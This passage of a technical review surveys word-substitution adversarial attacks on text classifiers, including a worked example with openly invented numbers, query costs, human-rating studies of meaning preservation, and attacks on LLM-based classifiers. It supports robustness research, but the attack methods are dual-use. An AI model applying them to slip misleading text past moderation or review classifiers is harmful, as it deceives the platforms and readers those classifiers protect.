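In this example, the attack starts from an invented review, "A gripping story with superb acting and a moving ending". It follows Jin and colleagues' greedy procedure and requires a similarity of at least 0.878 between each altered text and the original. TextAttack's version of TextFooler would skip this check for such a short text. All the numbers are invented.

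Query 1 submits the original, and the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.96. Queries 2 to 11 delete one word each.

| | A | gripping | story | with | superb | acting | and | a | moving | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Probability of positive | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
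| Importance | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Without the stop words, the order is "superb", "moving", "gripping", "ending", "acting", "story". Each of the first three words has three candidates that pass the part-of-speech check. The attack keeps accepted swaps in the text while it tests the next word.

| Word | Candidate | Similarity to original | Query | Probability of positive | Decision |
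|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 0.98 | 12 | 0.93 | Reject |
| superb | fine | 0.96 | 13 | 0.78 | Accept: lowest probability |
| superb | lavish | 0.86 | None | | Filter out |
| moving | touching | 0.95 | 14 | 0.74 | Reject |
| moving | sentimental | 0.93 | 15 | 0.61 | Accept: lowest probability |
| moving | shifting | 0.87 | None | | Filter out |
| gripping | thrilling | 0.92 | 16 | 0.58 | Reject: label still positive |
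| gripping | tense | 0.90 | 17 | 0.46 | Accept: label changes |
| gripping | fraught | 0.89 | 18 | 0.41 | Reject: label changes, but less similar |

The attack succeeds after 18 queries with "A tense story with fine acting and a sentimental ending". It changes three of the ten words, and the similarity of 0.90 is above the threshold. An implementation that queried the classifier before filtering would need 20 queries, because it would also submit "lavish" and "shifting".

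Most readers would probably still call the new review positive, but it is less favourable. "Fine" is weaker than "superb", "tense" describes the story without clearly praising it, and "sentimental" can be a criticism. The better synonyms "excellent", "touching" and "thrilling" all passed the filter with higher similarities, but the greedy rule rejected them because they had less effect on the classifier.

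Similarity affected only the choice between "tense" and "fraught", after two swaps had already weakened the review. The attack also never tested whether the label would stay negative if "superb" or "moving" were restored. Testing both would take only two more queries and might preserve an important word.

### What the published attacks cost

In 2020, Li and colleagues compared how many queries three complete attacks made to fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The classifier that detected fake news was 97.8% accurate before the attacks.

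| Attack | Queries per article, fake news | Accuracy after attack, fake news | Words changed, fake news | Queries per review, IMDB | Seconds per review, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 28,508 | 58.3% | 1.1% | 6,493 | 2,582 |
| TextFooler | 4,403 | 19.3% | 11.7% | 1,134 | 42.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,558 | 15.5% | 1.1% | 454 | 16.0 |

The figures for the genetic attack are less reliable because they come from 50 texts per dataset, compared with 1,000 for the other attacks. They also don't fit the published settings. As Alzantot and colleagues describe it, the attack needs at most four queries to choose each swap and one to score each text, or about 6,200 queries over 20 generations. An average of 28,508 queries must come from different settings or a different implementation.

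Running time depends on more than the search. Dividing the seconds by the queries gives about 0.04 seconds per query for both TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but 0.40 for the genetic attack. Part of the difference probably comes from the language model that the genetic attack runs to check its candidates. Alzantot and colleagues themselves measured only 43.5 seconds per successful attack on IMDB, but they attacked a small LSTM and shortened the reviews to 100 words. The times in the table apply to particular programs running on 2020 hardware.

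These attacks also take candidates from different sources and apply different filters. BERT-Attack and TextFooler use nearly the same greedy search, but BERT-Attack may need fewer queries because BERT's candidates change the classifier's output more. Yoo and colleagues criticise Jin and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack because TextFooler filtered candidates with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack used a language model. They describe a worse case, in which a paper claimed its sampling method beat the genetic attack but applied no filters to protect meaning.

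### The same candidates with different searches

The benchmark that compared word rankings also compared whole searches, again with the same candidates and filters for each. Yoo and colleagues required matching parts of speech, set every similarity threshold to 0.9, and didn't let any search change a word twice.

The next table gives two of their comparisons against BERT. The success rates cover all the texts attacked, but the shares of words changed cover only texts on which every search succeeded, so that no method gains from being measured on easier texts.

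| Search | Yelp, counter-fitted vectors: success | Queries | Words changed | MR, HowNet: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% | 53.6% | 59 | 7.69% |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% | 78.6% | 214 | 6.14% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% | 81.2% | 632 | 6.10% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% | 80.0% | 1,670 | 6.41% |
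| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% | 82.4% | 2,039 | 6.46% |

Most of the improvement over ranked greedy search on MR comes from considering every position at each step. Widening the beam to eight then adds only 2.6 points and triples the number of queries. Yoo and colleagues suggest this may be because the problem is approximately submodular, meaning a swap tends to add less when the text already contains other swaps. If so, choosing the best swap at each step will usually come close to the best combination.

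The genetic search used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm search had an average success rate 1.2 points higher than the beam search but needed about six times as many queries, even excluding one extreme case. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for longer ones, which seems sensible for most robustness tests.

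The number of queries the swarm needs depends heavily on the implementation. Zang and colleagues' description implies about one query per particle per round, or roughly 1,260 for 60 particles and 20 rounds. Yoo and colleagues' version generates the possible swaps at every position before it samples one, so its number of queries grows sharply with text length.

### Fewer changes but more chances to find a bad swap

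On Yelp, beam search changed less than half as many words as ranked greedy search. In a 152-word review, it changed about five words instead of ten. The altered texts were also slightly more similar to the originals (0.950 compared with 0.928), and their perplexity rose by 20% instead of 47%. Yoo and colleagues conclude that beam search produces better adversarial examples. Fewer swaps mean fewer chances to change the meaning, but no people rated these texts.

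A stronger search also tests many more texts. On Yelp, beam search tested about 29 times as many as the ranked search, so it had far more chances to find a bad replacement that the filters missed.

The figures for words changed don't show how serious this is, because they cover only the texts that every search attacked successfully. Beam search's nine extra points of success on Yelp come from reviews that were harder to attack, and its altered versions of those reviews may be worse. Raters would have to compare them with its altered versions of easier reviews to find out.

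A search could instead prefer similar words from the start, for example by choosing the closest synonym among the candidates that lower the correct class's probability by some minimum amount. After succeeding, it could undo unnecessary changes. In the worked run, a low enough minimum would have let it choose "touching" over "sentimental". Such a search would probably need more queries and succeed less often.

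### Reporting a query budget

The benchmark's average query counts cover only successful attacks, which can leave out most of the queries an attacker makes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 texts with 200 queries each and uses 1,000 queries on each of the 60 failures. The average is 200 queries for the successes and 680 for all texts. Including the queries used on failures, the attacker makes 1,700 queries for every success.

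A useful report gives the success rate at several fixed limits, such as 100, 500 and 1,000 queries per text, and counts a text as a failure when the limit runs out. It also states:

- whether the count includes the original text, the ranking, repeated submissions and any queries used to prepare the attack;
- the average over all attacked texts, including failures;
- the lengths of the texts and how many the attacker tried;
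- the candidates, the filters and the share of words changed.

The best search method depends on the query budget. On Yelp and MR, Yoo and colleagues found that ranked greedy search did best at small budgets, but plain greedy and beam search overtook it at larger ones. At the smallest budgets, trying words in random order worked better than ranking them by deletion, because random order uses no queries on ranking.

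Maheshwary and colleagues compared their ranking method with other attacks, using the same search space as each one. Against BERT on IMDB, in the particle swarm attack's search space, their method succeeded on 97.4% of reviews with 737 queries, while particle swarm search succeeded on 99.0% with 81,350. In the genetic attack's search space, their method succeeded on 71.1% with 379 queries, compared with 66.3% and 7,945 for the genetic search. The population searches therefore have little or no advantage on long reviews, despite using many more queries.

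### Searches that learn from earlier queries

Most searches start each new text without using the results of earlier queries. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reuse those results in two ways. They train a logistic regression to predict which altered texts succeed, and use its coefficients to rank words in later texts without deleting each one. They also record the direction in which the most effective swap moved a word's vector, and for the next word they test only candidates that would move its vector in a similar direction.

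With greedy search on IMDB, this reduced the average number of queries from 1,134 to 404, while accuracy after the attack and the share of words changed stayed almost the same. The learned ranking alone needed 430 queries but changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%. The direction rule alone needed 829 queries and changed only 4.2%. On AG's News, the full method nearly halved the number of queries but raised the share of words changed from 22.0% to 26.6%.

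Li and Yang claim that their method cuts queries by a factor of 3 to 30, but the greedy results show a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8. The larger reductions are for the genetic attack, whose queries on IMDB fell from 6,493 to 212. They also reduced its population from 60 to about five and allowed about 140 generations, so the reduction can't all be due to the learning. The share of words that were changed rose from 4.9% to 7.6%. In one of their examples, a patient's "got in quickly" at a clinic became "got in sooner", which adds a comparison that the original didn't contain.

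Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the texts already submitted and their scores, then uses it to predict a score for each untested text and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The search next submits a text whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. This replaces some queries with computation on the attacker's own machine. If the score measures only the classifier's error, the search favours words that mislead the classifier, whether or not they keep the text's meaning.

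Some newer attacks use the older population methods. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses a discrete particle swarm because replacing words through several layers of association creates a very large search space. It looks for short chains of association so that readers can still work out the original word. That is a weaker aim than synonymy, since a reader may recover a word from an associated word that doesn't share its meaning.

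## How people judge the altered texts

Automatic scores can't settle whether an altered text keeps its meaning, so several research groups have asked people. Their results differ widely, even for the same attack. TextFooler's developers report an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an independent group estimates that only about 4% of the altered texts that fool the classifier keep their meaning. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the raters saw and were asked.

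### The attack makers' own studies

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 altered reviews from MR, made to fool an LSTM, and 100 altered sentence pairs from SNLI, made to fool BERT.

| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Original and altered text given the same label | 92% | 85% |
| Grammar of originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
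| Grammar of altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |

The judges rated similarity as "similar" (1), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0). An average of 0.91 could mean that 91% of the texts were rated similar and 9% dissimilar, or that 82% were rated similar and 18% ambiguous. The study also has no comparison pairs, such as reviews with one word changed to its antonym. Without them, we can't tell how much a text had to change before these judges stopped calling it similar.

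To evaluate BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the annotators' majority label was correct for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, the share fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, so changing those words makes the pair hard to judge. But the classifier has to judge the relation between the two sentences, so many of these changes probably altered the correct answer.

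Raters also make mistakes on unaltered texts, so the 15% of altered IMDB reviews with a wrong label didn't all lose their sentiment. Let a be the raters' accuracy on originals and b their accuracy on altered texts. If there are two labels and raters err equally often on both kinds of text, the share of texts whose correct label really changed is

s = (a − b) / (2a − 1)

For BERT-Attack on IMDB, this gives (0.91 − 0.85) / 0.82, or about 7%. Zang and colleagues tested three attacks on SST-2, where raters gave the original label to 90.0% of unaltered texts. The same calculation gives 19% for the genetic attack, 23% for SememePSO and 29% for the WordNet attack.

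Li and colleagues also report a "semantic" score of 3.9 out of 5 for altered IMDB reviews and 4.1 for the originals. If the annotators had compared each text with its original, the originals should have scored 5. The score therefore seems to measure how much sense a text makes by itself. It can't support the claim that the altered reviews mean the same as the originals.

### Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning

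Morris and colleagues object that earlier studies often asked only how "similar" two texts were. Two texts that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things. The researchers instead showed crowdworkers the original and the altered text side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

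Ten workers rated each pair, with 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues counted meaning as preserved if the average rating was at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The workers were therefore mostly unsure whether TextFooler's texts preserved meaning, and leaned towards saying the genetic attack's did not.

The workers also often disagreed with one another. On average, only 5.09 of the ten chose the most popular answer for a pair. With three raters instead of ten, the result for a single text would often depend on who rated it.

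In a separate test, workers saw a shuffled mix of original and altered MR reviews and judged which ones a computer had altered. They identified 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered but wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals. Their accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Thresholds set from the ratings

Morris and colleagues then used ratings to choose stricter filters. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the word pairs by the cosine between their counter-fitted vectors and used the average rating for each group to choose a minimum cosine of 0.90.

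With that limit in place, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. This threshold applies to a BERT encoder fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity, not to USE, whose scores follow a different scale.

They added a grammar checker and ran the stricter TextFooler on the same datasets.

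| Dataset | Average rating, original TextFooler | Average rating, stricter version | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. On Yelp, the rating still fell slightly short of the target of 4. Workers also found the altered texts harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time on MR. A weak search doesn't explain the low success rates, because replacing TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic one on MR raised success only to 12.0% and took 4,432 queries per text instead of 27.

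Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also discard acceptable swaps. Morris and colleagues set them where the average rating reached 4 ("agree"), but workers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted some swaps with much lower similarity scores. The objection is sound, but the thresholds can also let through texts that most raters would reject, because 4 is only an average. The success rates under these stricter thresholds may therefore overstate or understate how often a valid adversarial example exists.

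Hauser and colleagues tried looser limits on TextFooler and always compared the altered text with the original instead of the previous version. These are the success rates against ordinary BERT classifiers, with Yelp reviews limited to 80 words.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine (USE) | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
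| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The second row has the same limits as the usual TextFooler, which succeeded on 85.0% of the news items and 90.5% of the reviews. Comparing each version with the original alone removed most of the news successes, which suggests that many of them depended on gradual drift. No raters judged the texts produced under these limits, so the table shows how much the success rate depends on the thresholds, but not which row is right.

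### Rating one swap at a time

In their main study, Hauser and colleagues had crowdworkers judge single-word swaps from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, workers saw 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 in a window of 11 words, with the changed word highlighted. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the change preserves the meaning in general. Ten workers rated each isolated pair, and five rated each swap in context.

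| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Above 5 in context | Above 6 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

All the averages are below 4, the neutral answer. PWWS's average drops the most when workers see the context, as one would expect from an attack that picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The two attacks based on BERT score slightly higher with context than without it, but still far below TextFooler. BAE scores lowest, even though it has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks.

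### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues call an altered text valid if every swap in it has an average rating above a cut-off, which they suggest setting at 5 ("somewhat agree") to 6 ("agree"). With q for the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) for the share of successful texts that contain i swaps, they estimate the share of valid texts as

p(valid) = Σ p(i) × q^i

For TextFooler and a cut-off of 5, q is 0.24. The chance that a text contains only acceptable swaps then falls quickly as the number of swaps grows:

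- One swap: 24%
- Two swaps: 0.24² = 5.8%
- Three swaps: 0.24³ = 1.4%

Their result for all of TextFooler's successful texts is about 4%. This can be roughly checked, because they report that 26% of the texts TextFooler produced from Yelp training reviews, and 11% of those from AG's News, differed from the original by only one or two words. If half of these had one swap and half had two, the formula would give 4% to 5% for Yelp and 2% to 3% for AG's News. Nearly all the texts that are valid under the formula would have one or two swaps.

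The estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The estimate for PWWS is slightly below TextFooler's and is harder to reproduce. Only 13% of PWWS's swaps were acceptable in context, so about a quarter of its texts would need to have just one swap to reach that estimate. Perhaps the calculation also includes the ratings without context, where 21% of PWWS's swaps scored above 5. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

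### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

The formula assumes that whether one swap is acceptable tells us nothing about the others in the same text. That is unlikely, since some texts offer many good synonyms and others few. Suppose that 60% of the swaps are acceptable in a third of the texts, and 6% in the rest. The overall share is still 24%, but the chance that all three swaps in a text are acceptable rises from 1.4% to

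1/3 × 0.60³ + 2/3 × 0.06³ = 7.2%

In the most extreme case, each text contains only good swaps or only bad ones, and 24% of texts with three swaps would be valid. Dependence between swaps could therefore make the estimate several times too low, but about three quarters of these texts would still fail.

Hauser and colleagues accept that swaps aren't independent but think their estimate is probably too generous. They argue that readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is fine alone. This is plausible, as small losses can add up. They also argue that most of the attacks choose the last swap for its similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. This makes the estimate too generous for a text with several swaps, because the earlier swaps must be worse than average. But in a text with one swap, that swap is also the last, so it should be better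 than average. Since most of the valid examples are texts with one swap, the overall effect could go either way.

The choice of cut-off has little effect on the conclusion that most texts with three swaps are invalid. Raising it from 5 to 6 halves TextFooler's share of acceptable swaps and lowers the share of valid three-swap texts from 1.4% to 0.2%. For half of these texts to be valid, 79% of the swaps would have to be acceptable, and hardly any reasonable cut-off would give that share when the average rating is below neutral.

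Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 24 acceptable swaps in a sample of 100, the true share could easily be from 16% to 32%, which would put the chance that three swaps are all acceptable between 0.4% and 3.3%.

A more serious gap is that the study did not measure how often its workers reject good synonyms. It used pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" only to screen out careless workers. It could have measured this by having people choose careful replacements for words in the same sentences and asking the workers to rate those too. Without that comparison, the figure of 96% to 99% is too precise, but the ratings are strong evidence that most texts with several swaps fail a strict test of meaning.

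### Success rates corrected by raters

Herel and colleagues avoid the independence problem by having people rate complete texts. Five raters, all native English speakers or certified at the highest level, scored up to 100 pairs per setting on a scale from 1 to 4. Pairs with an average score of at least 2.5 counted as similar in meaning. They multiply the attack's success rate by the share of similar pairs to get what they call the real attack success rate.

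The table gives results for TextFooler, with USE as its sentence encoder, against RoBERTa-based classifiers. The share of similar pairs is calculated from the two success rates.

| Dataset | Reported success | Pairs judged similar | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Tweets labelled for offensive language | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |

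Herel and colleagues summarise their results by saying that up to 70% of adversarial examples are invalid, but their Yelp result implies 92%. Yelp reviews are long, and TextFooler changed 10.6% of their words, or about 16 words in a 152-word review. Any of these changes could alter the meaning. Even allowing for the small sample, the corrected rate on Yelp is probably no higher than 14%.

The correction also shows that a low success rate doesn't guarantee good texts. With Herel and colleagues' own encoder, the stricter TextFooler succeeded on 8.2% of Yelp reviews, and raters rejected nearly half of those successes.

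### People as attackers

If automated attacks fail because they choose words badly, people should be able to do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), using the same 170 IMDB reviews as the later study of human strategies. Crowdworkers fooled the RoBERTa classifier 86% of the time when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but 49% of the time when they had to preserve both. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often.

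Other people then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 to 5 without seeing the original. A text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating was on the correct side of 3. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Success with sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
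| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| BAE (replacement only) | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |

These percentages somewhat favour the attackers because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average of exactly 3, whose sentiment was the least clear. Even so, the workers did surprisingly poorly, changing the sentiment along with the classifier's answer in 42% of their successes, although their instructions told them not to. The task took 111 minutes on average, nearly twice the expected hour, so fatigue may have contributed.

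Among the texts that kept their sentiment, those altered by people weren't significantly more natural than those altered by programs. Mozes and colleagues conclude that substituting single words may be too restrictive even for people, and suggest studying attacks that reword whole phrases. Their results support the view that good substitutions are hard to find, but don't show that they are rare, because the workers made far fewer attempts than the programs.

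### A large reader study

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) covers much more than the earlier studies, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts from three datasets and nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 72% of altered texts and 89% of originals. They identified 60.3% of the altered texts as changed by a computer and picked out 52.38% of the changed words.

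The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that existing attacks aren't effective in practice when people interact with the system. People still gave nearly three quarters of the altered texts the correct label, and about 40% passed as unaltered even though readers knew to look for alterations. People reading reviews in the ordinary way would probably notice fewer. But correct labels dropped by 17 points, so attack makers can't assume that an altered text keeps its original label.

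*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* reports a smaller comparison of attacks. Its two raters gave the correct label more often to TextFooler's texts than to BAE's, but found BAE's more natural.

### Why the results diverge

The studies of TextFooler are easiest to compare side by side.

| Study | Dataset and victim | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
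| Jin and colleagues | MR, LSTM | Similarity of whole texts | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | MR, BERT | Whether highlighted changes preserve meaning | 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Herel and colleagues | MR, RoBERTa | Similarity in meaning of whole texts | 43% similar |
| Hauser and colleagues | AG's News and Yelp, BERT | Whether one swap preserves meaning | 24% acceptable |
| Jin and colleagues | MR, LSTM | Label | 92% the same |
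| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB, RoBERTa | Sentiment | 93% preserved |

The two results for labels are close, although one comes from the attack's developers and the other from independent researchers. The results for meaning differ much more.

Morris and colleagues warn that a common crowdsourcing template, which asks how similar two sentences are, favours synonym attacks. Workers can misjudge meaning even when the question is clear. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers had to add this pair to the instructions as an example of a changed meaning.

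But the wording of the question can't explain the whole gap. Herel and colleagues also asked whether two texts had a similar meaning, and told raters to ignore typos and grammar. Their raters still judged only 43% of pairs similar on MR, where Jin and colleagues reported 0.91. Other differences could account for part of the gap. Herel and colleagues gave raters no "ambiguous" option, used texts that had fooled a stronger classifier, and may have used a different implementation of the attack.

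A rater comparing two 200-word reviews may miss a change that would be obvious if highlighted, so Hauser and colleagues insist on showing the changed passage. But an 11-word fragment can leave out context that makes a swap acceptable, such as an earlier mention of the company that "the chipmaker" refers to. Highlighting the changed words in the complete text avoids both problems.

Ratings vary by dataset, and Yelp had the lowest in both studies that compared it with MR. Label judgements also depend heavily on the task, as the fall from 90% to 70% on MNLI shows. The attack matters at least as much. For example, Fazla and colleagues report 7% for preserved meaning with an attack that also deletes words.

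Two educated volunteers may read more carefully than crowdworkers, but they may also judge texts in similar ways or want the project to succeed. Crowdworkers are more independent of the researchers, but the researchers need to test them for careless answers.

Some recent studies use a language model instead of human judges. *perturber* (2026), which describes a text-rewriting service, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs of texts. It also measured how many characters had changed, to make sure that high scores didn't come from almost identical texts. This precaution is less useful for word substitution, where the texts are almost identical by design and one word can reverse the meaning. A better test is to include pairs that differ by one antonym and check that the model rejects them.

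*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), which tests models that turn texts into vectors, accepts a type of rewriting if its average rating is at least 3 out of 5. Morris and colleagues require 4. TextFooler's average of 3.28 would meet the first threshold but not the second, although the questions in the two studies differed slightly.

### Meaning or label

One of Mozes and colleagues' examples shows why the two kinds of result can differ so much. A reviewer wonders how famous actors could take part in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive. The altered sentence praises the film, but the rest of the review is so hostile that raters still gave the complete review the most negative score possible.

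In a study of rater judgements, this text counts as keeping its original label but not its original meaning. Which result matters depends on the claim the example is meant to support.

An attacker may only need to preserve the correct label. Someone who wants a program to classify a hostile review as favourable needs readers to recognise it as hostile, but may not care whether every sentence keeps its meaning. The classifier has also made a real mistake, because the altered review is still negative. On this view, a test that rejects "neatest" underestimates the risk. However, an attacker who needs readers to receive a particular message, such as the facts in a news item, must also preserve the meaning.

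To show that a classifier treats equivalent texts differently, a paper must show that the original and altered texts mean the same. A 93% score for sentiment isn't enough, because a substitution can preserve the label and still change the meaning. "Neatest" is evidence for a positive review, so a classifier that becomes less confident of the negative label is responding correctly to that word. Its mistake is to give the word too much weight compared with the rest of the review, which is a different weakness from failing to recognise a synonym.

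Judgments of whether a text kept its meaning differ from judgments of whether it kept its correct answer, even when the same people judge the same texts. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) adds distracting material to exam-style questions for language models instead of replacing words. Five students judged 200 altered questions from each of four datasets, assessing the meaning and the correct answer separately.

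Depending on the dataset, 87% to 94% of the questions kept their meaning, and the share that kept their correct answer was 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher on each dataset. The gap between the two shares is often much wider in word substitution, because many words in a review can change without affecting its overall sentiment.

A substitution can change the correct label even when people give the altered text high ratings for meaning, as the change from "kid" to "girl" in textual entailment shows. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* describes its ratings of quality and fluency as only indirect evidence about labels, and checks the labels separately.

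### Rating a sample of results

Someone who has run an attack, or has the altered texts from a published one, can check the result with a modest number of ratings:

1. **Decide what to test.** If the claim is that the classifier gives wrong answers, test the label. If the claim is that it fails on equivalent texts, test the meaning as well.
2. **Draw a random sample.** Take about 100 successful examples from each dataset. Don't use the examples printed in a paper, and don't leave out texts that look broken.
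3. **Add controls.** Include unaltered texts in the label test. In the meaning test, include pairs with one antonym and pairs with a synonym that a careful person chose. The antonyms catch raters who approve everything, and the synonyms catch those who reject every change.
4. **Test the label first.** Show each text alone, without the original or the classifier's answer, and ask for its class. Allow "unclear" as an answer. No rater should see both versions of a text.
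5. **Test the meaning with different raters.** Show both complete texts with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the original meaning. State in the instructions that a word can fit a sentence and still change what it means.
6. **Use several raters and fix the cut-off in advance.** Five fluent speakers per text are a reasonable minimum. Report how often they agree, and show the result for a stricter and a looser cut-off.
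7. **Correct the success rate.** Multiply it by the share of sampled texts that passed. Do this separately for the label and the meaning.

If an attack succeeds on 80% of texts and raters accept the meaning of 40 out of 100 successes, the corrected rate is 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%, so detecting a difference of a few points between two attacks would require a much larger sample.

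## How current and defended classifiers hold up

TextFooler's success rates of 80% to 93% against BERT date from 2019 and 2020. They were measured on one fairly small model with loose filters, so they don't describe today's text classifiers. But some recent attacks on newer classifiers have reported success rates just as high. A tester who gets such a rate has to work out whether the classifier mishandles ordinary synonyms or the attack was allowed to insert words that no careful writer would use.

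### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

| Study | Victim classifier | Attack and data | Feedback | Candidates and filters | Queries per text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belde and colleagues | DistilBERT | Every word scored, IMDB | Probabilities | WordNet synonyms | 425 (successes only) | 99% |
| Belde and colleagues | Llama 3 | Every word scored, IMDB | Probabilities | WordNet synonyms | 430 (successes only) | 98% |
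| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | OASIS, Yelp | Label only | Similarity of at least 0.9, at most 10% of words changed | At most 1,000 | 64.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | TDOA, two datasets | Label only | Similarity of about 0.94 | 1, plus 50 in preparation | 32.0% to 50.8% |
| *destroR* | Five Bangla encoders, retrained on attack outputs | BAE, four sentiment datasets | Label and confidence | Similarity of at least 0.7 | Not given | 54.2% |

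These rates can't be used to rank the models because they come from different attacks. Belde and colleagues' attack tries WordNet synonyms and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability the most, with no similarity test at that step. OASIS has access only to labels and must stay within two strict limits. Under the same conditions, Llama 3 might do as well as Qwen2.5 or better. Even the studies from 2026 tested models from 2025 or earlier, so these results aren't evidence about the newest ones.

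Comparisons within one study are safer. *PivotAttack* allows 100 queries per text and takes candidate replacements from counter-fitted vectors. It describes language models as highly vulnerable when only prompted and robust when fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 fit that description on only two of four datasets. Fine-tuning lowered OASIS's success rate from 60.4% to 41.2% on AG's News but raised it from 40.1% to 64.2% on Yelp.

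*From Insight to Exploit* explains that a prompted model answers in ordinary words, which a program then maps to a class. An attack on such a classifier therefore tests the prompt and the mapping as well as the model. Testers should keep the raw answers, because an apparent label change may be a mapping error.

An attack's success rate also depends on which texts are counted. *PivotAttack* first submits copies of a text with random words blanked out, and abandons the text if the label almost never changes. This saves queries, but the abandoned texts must still be counted as failures.

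Stronger encoders seem harder to fool with small edits. Fazla and colleagues counted the changed words in successful attacks on three misinformation classifiers, and most successes needed only one. With one to three changes, a recurrent network was the most vulnerable, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. With four or more, the order reversed. Fazla and colleagues take this as a sign that robust models require more extensive changes. That is plausible, but the order would also reverse if the attack eventually fooled all three models nearly every time, because a model with fewer successes at one to three changes would then have more at four or more.

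*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports that TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of texts against BERT, while BERT-Attack succeeded on 0% against RoBERTa. Such a small test can mislead. The 0% comes from seven attempts, and an attack with a true success rate of 35% would still fail seven times in a row about one time in 20. Both classifiers were also inaccurate. BERT was right on only 48% of the original texts in a two-class task, which is no better than chance. RoBERTa was right on just 35%, and robustness means little without accuracy, because a classifier that gives every text the same label is unaffected by any word substitution.

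### Retraining on attack outputs

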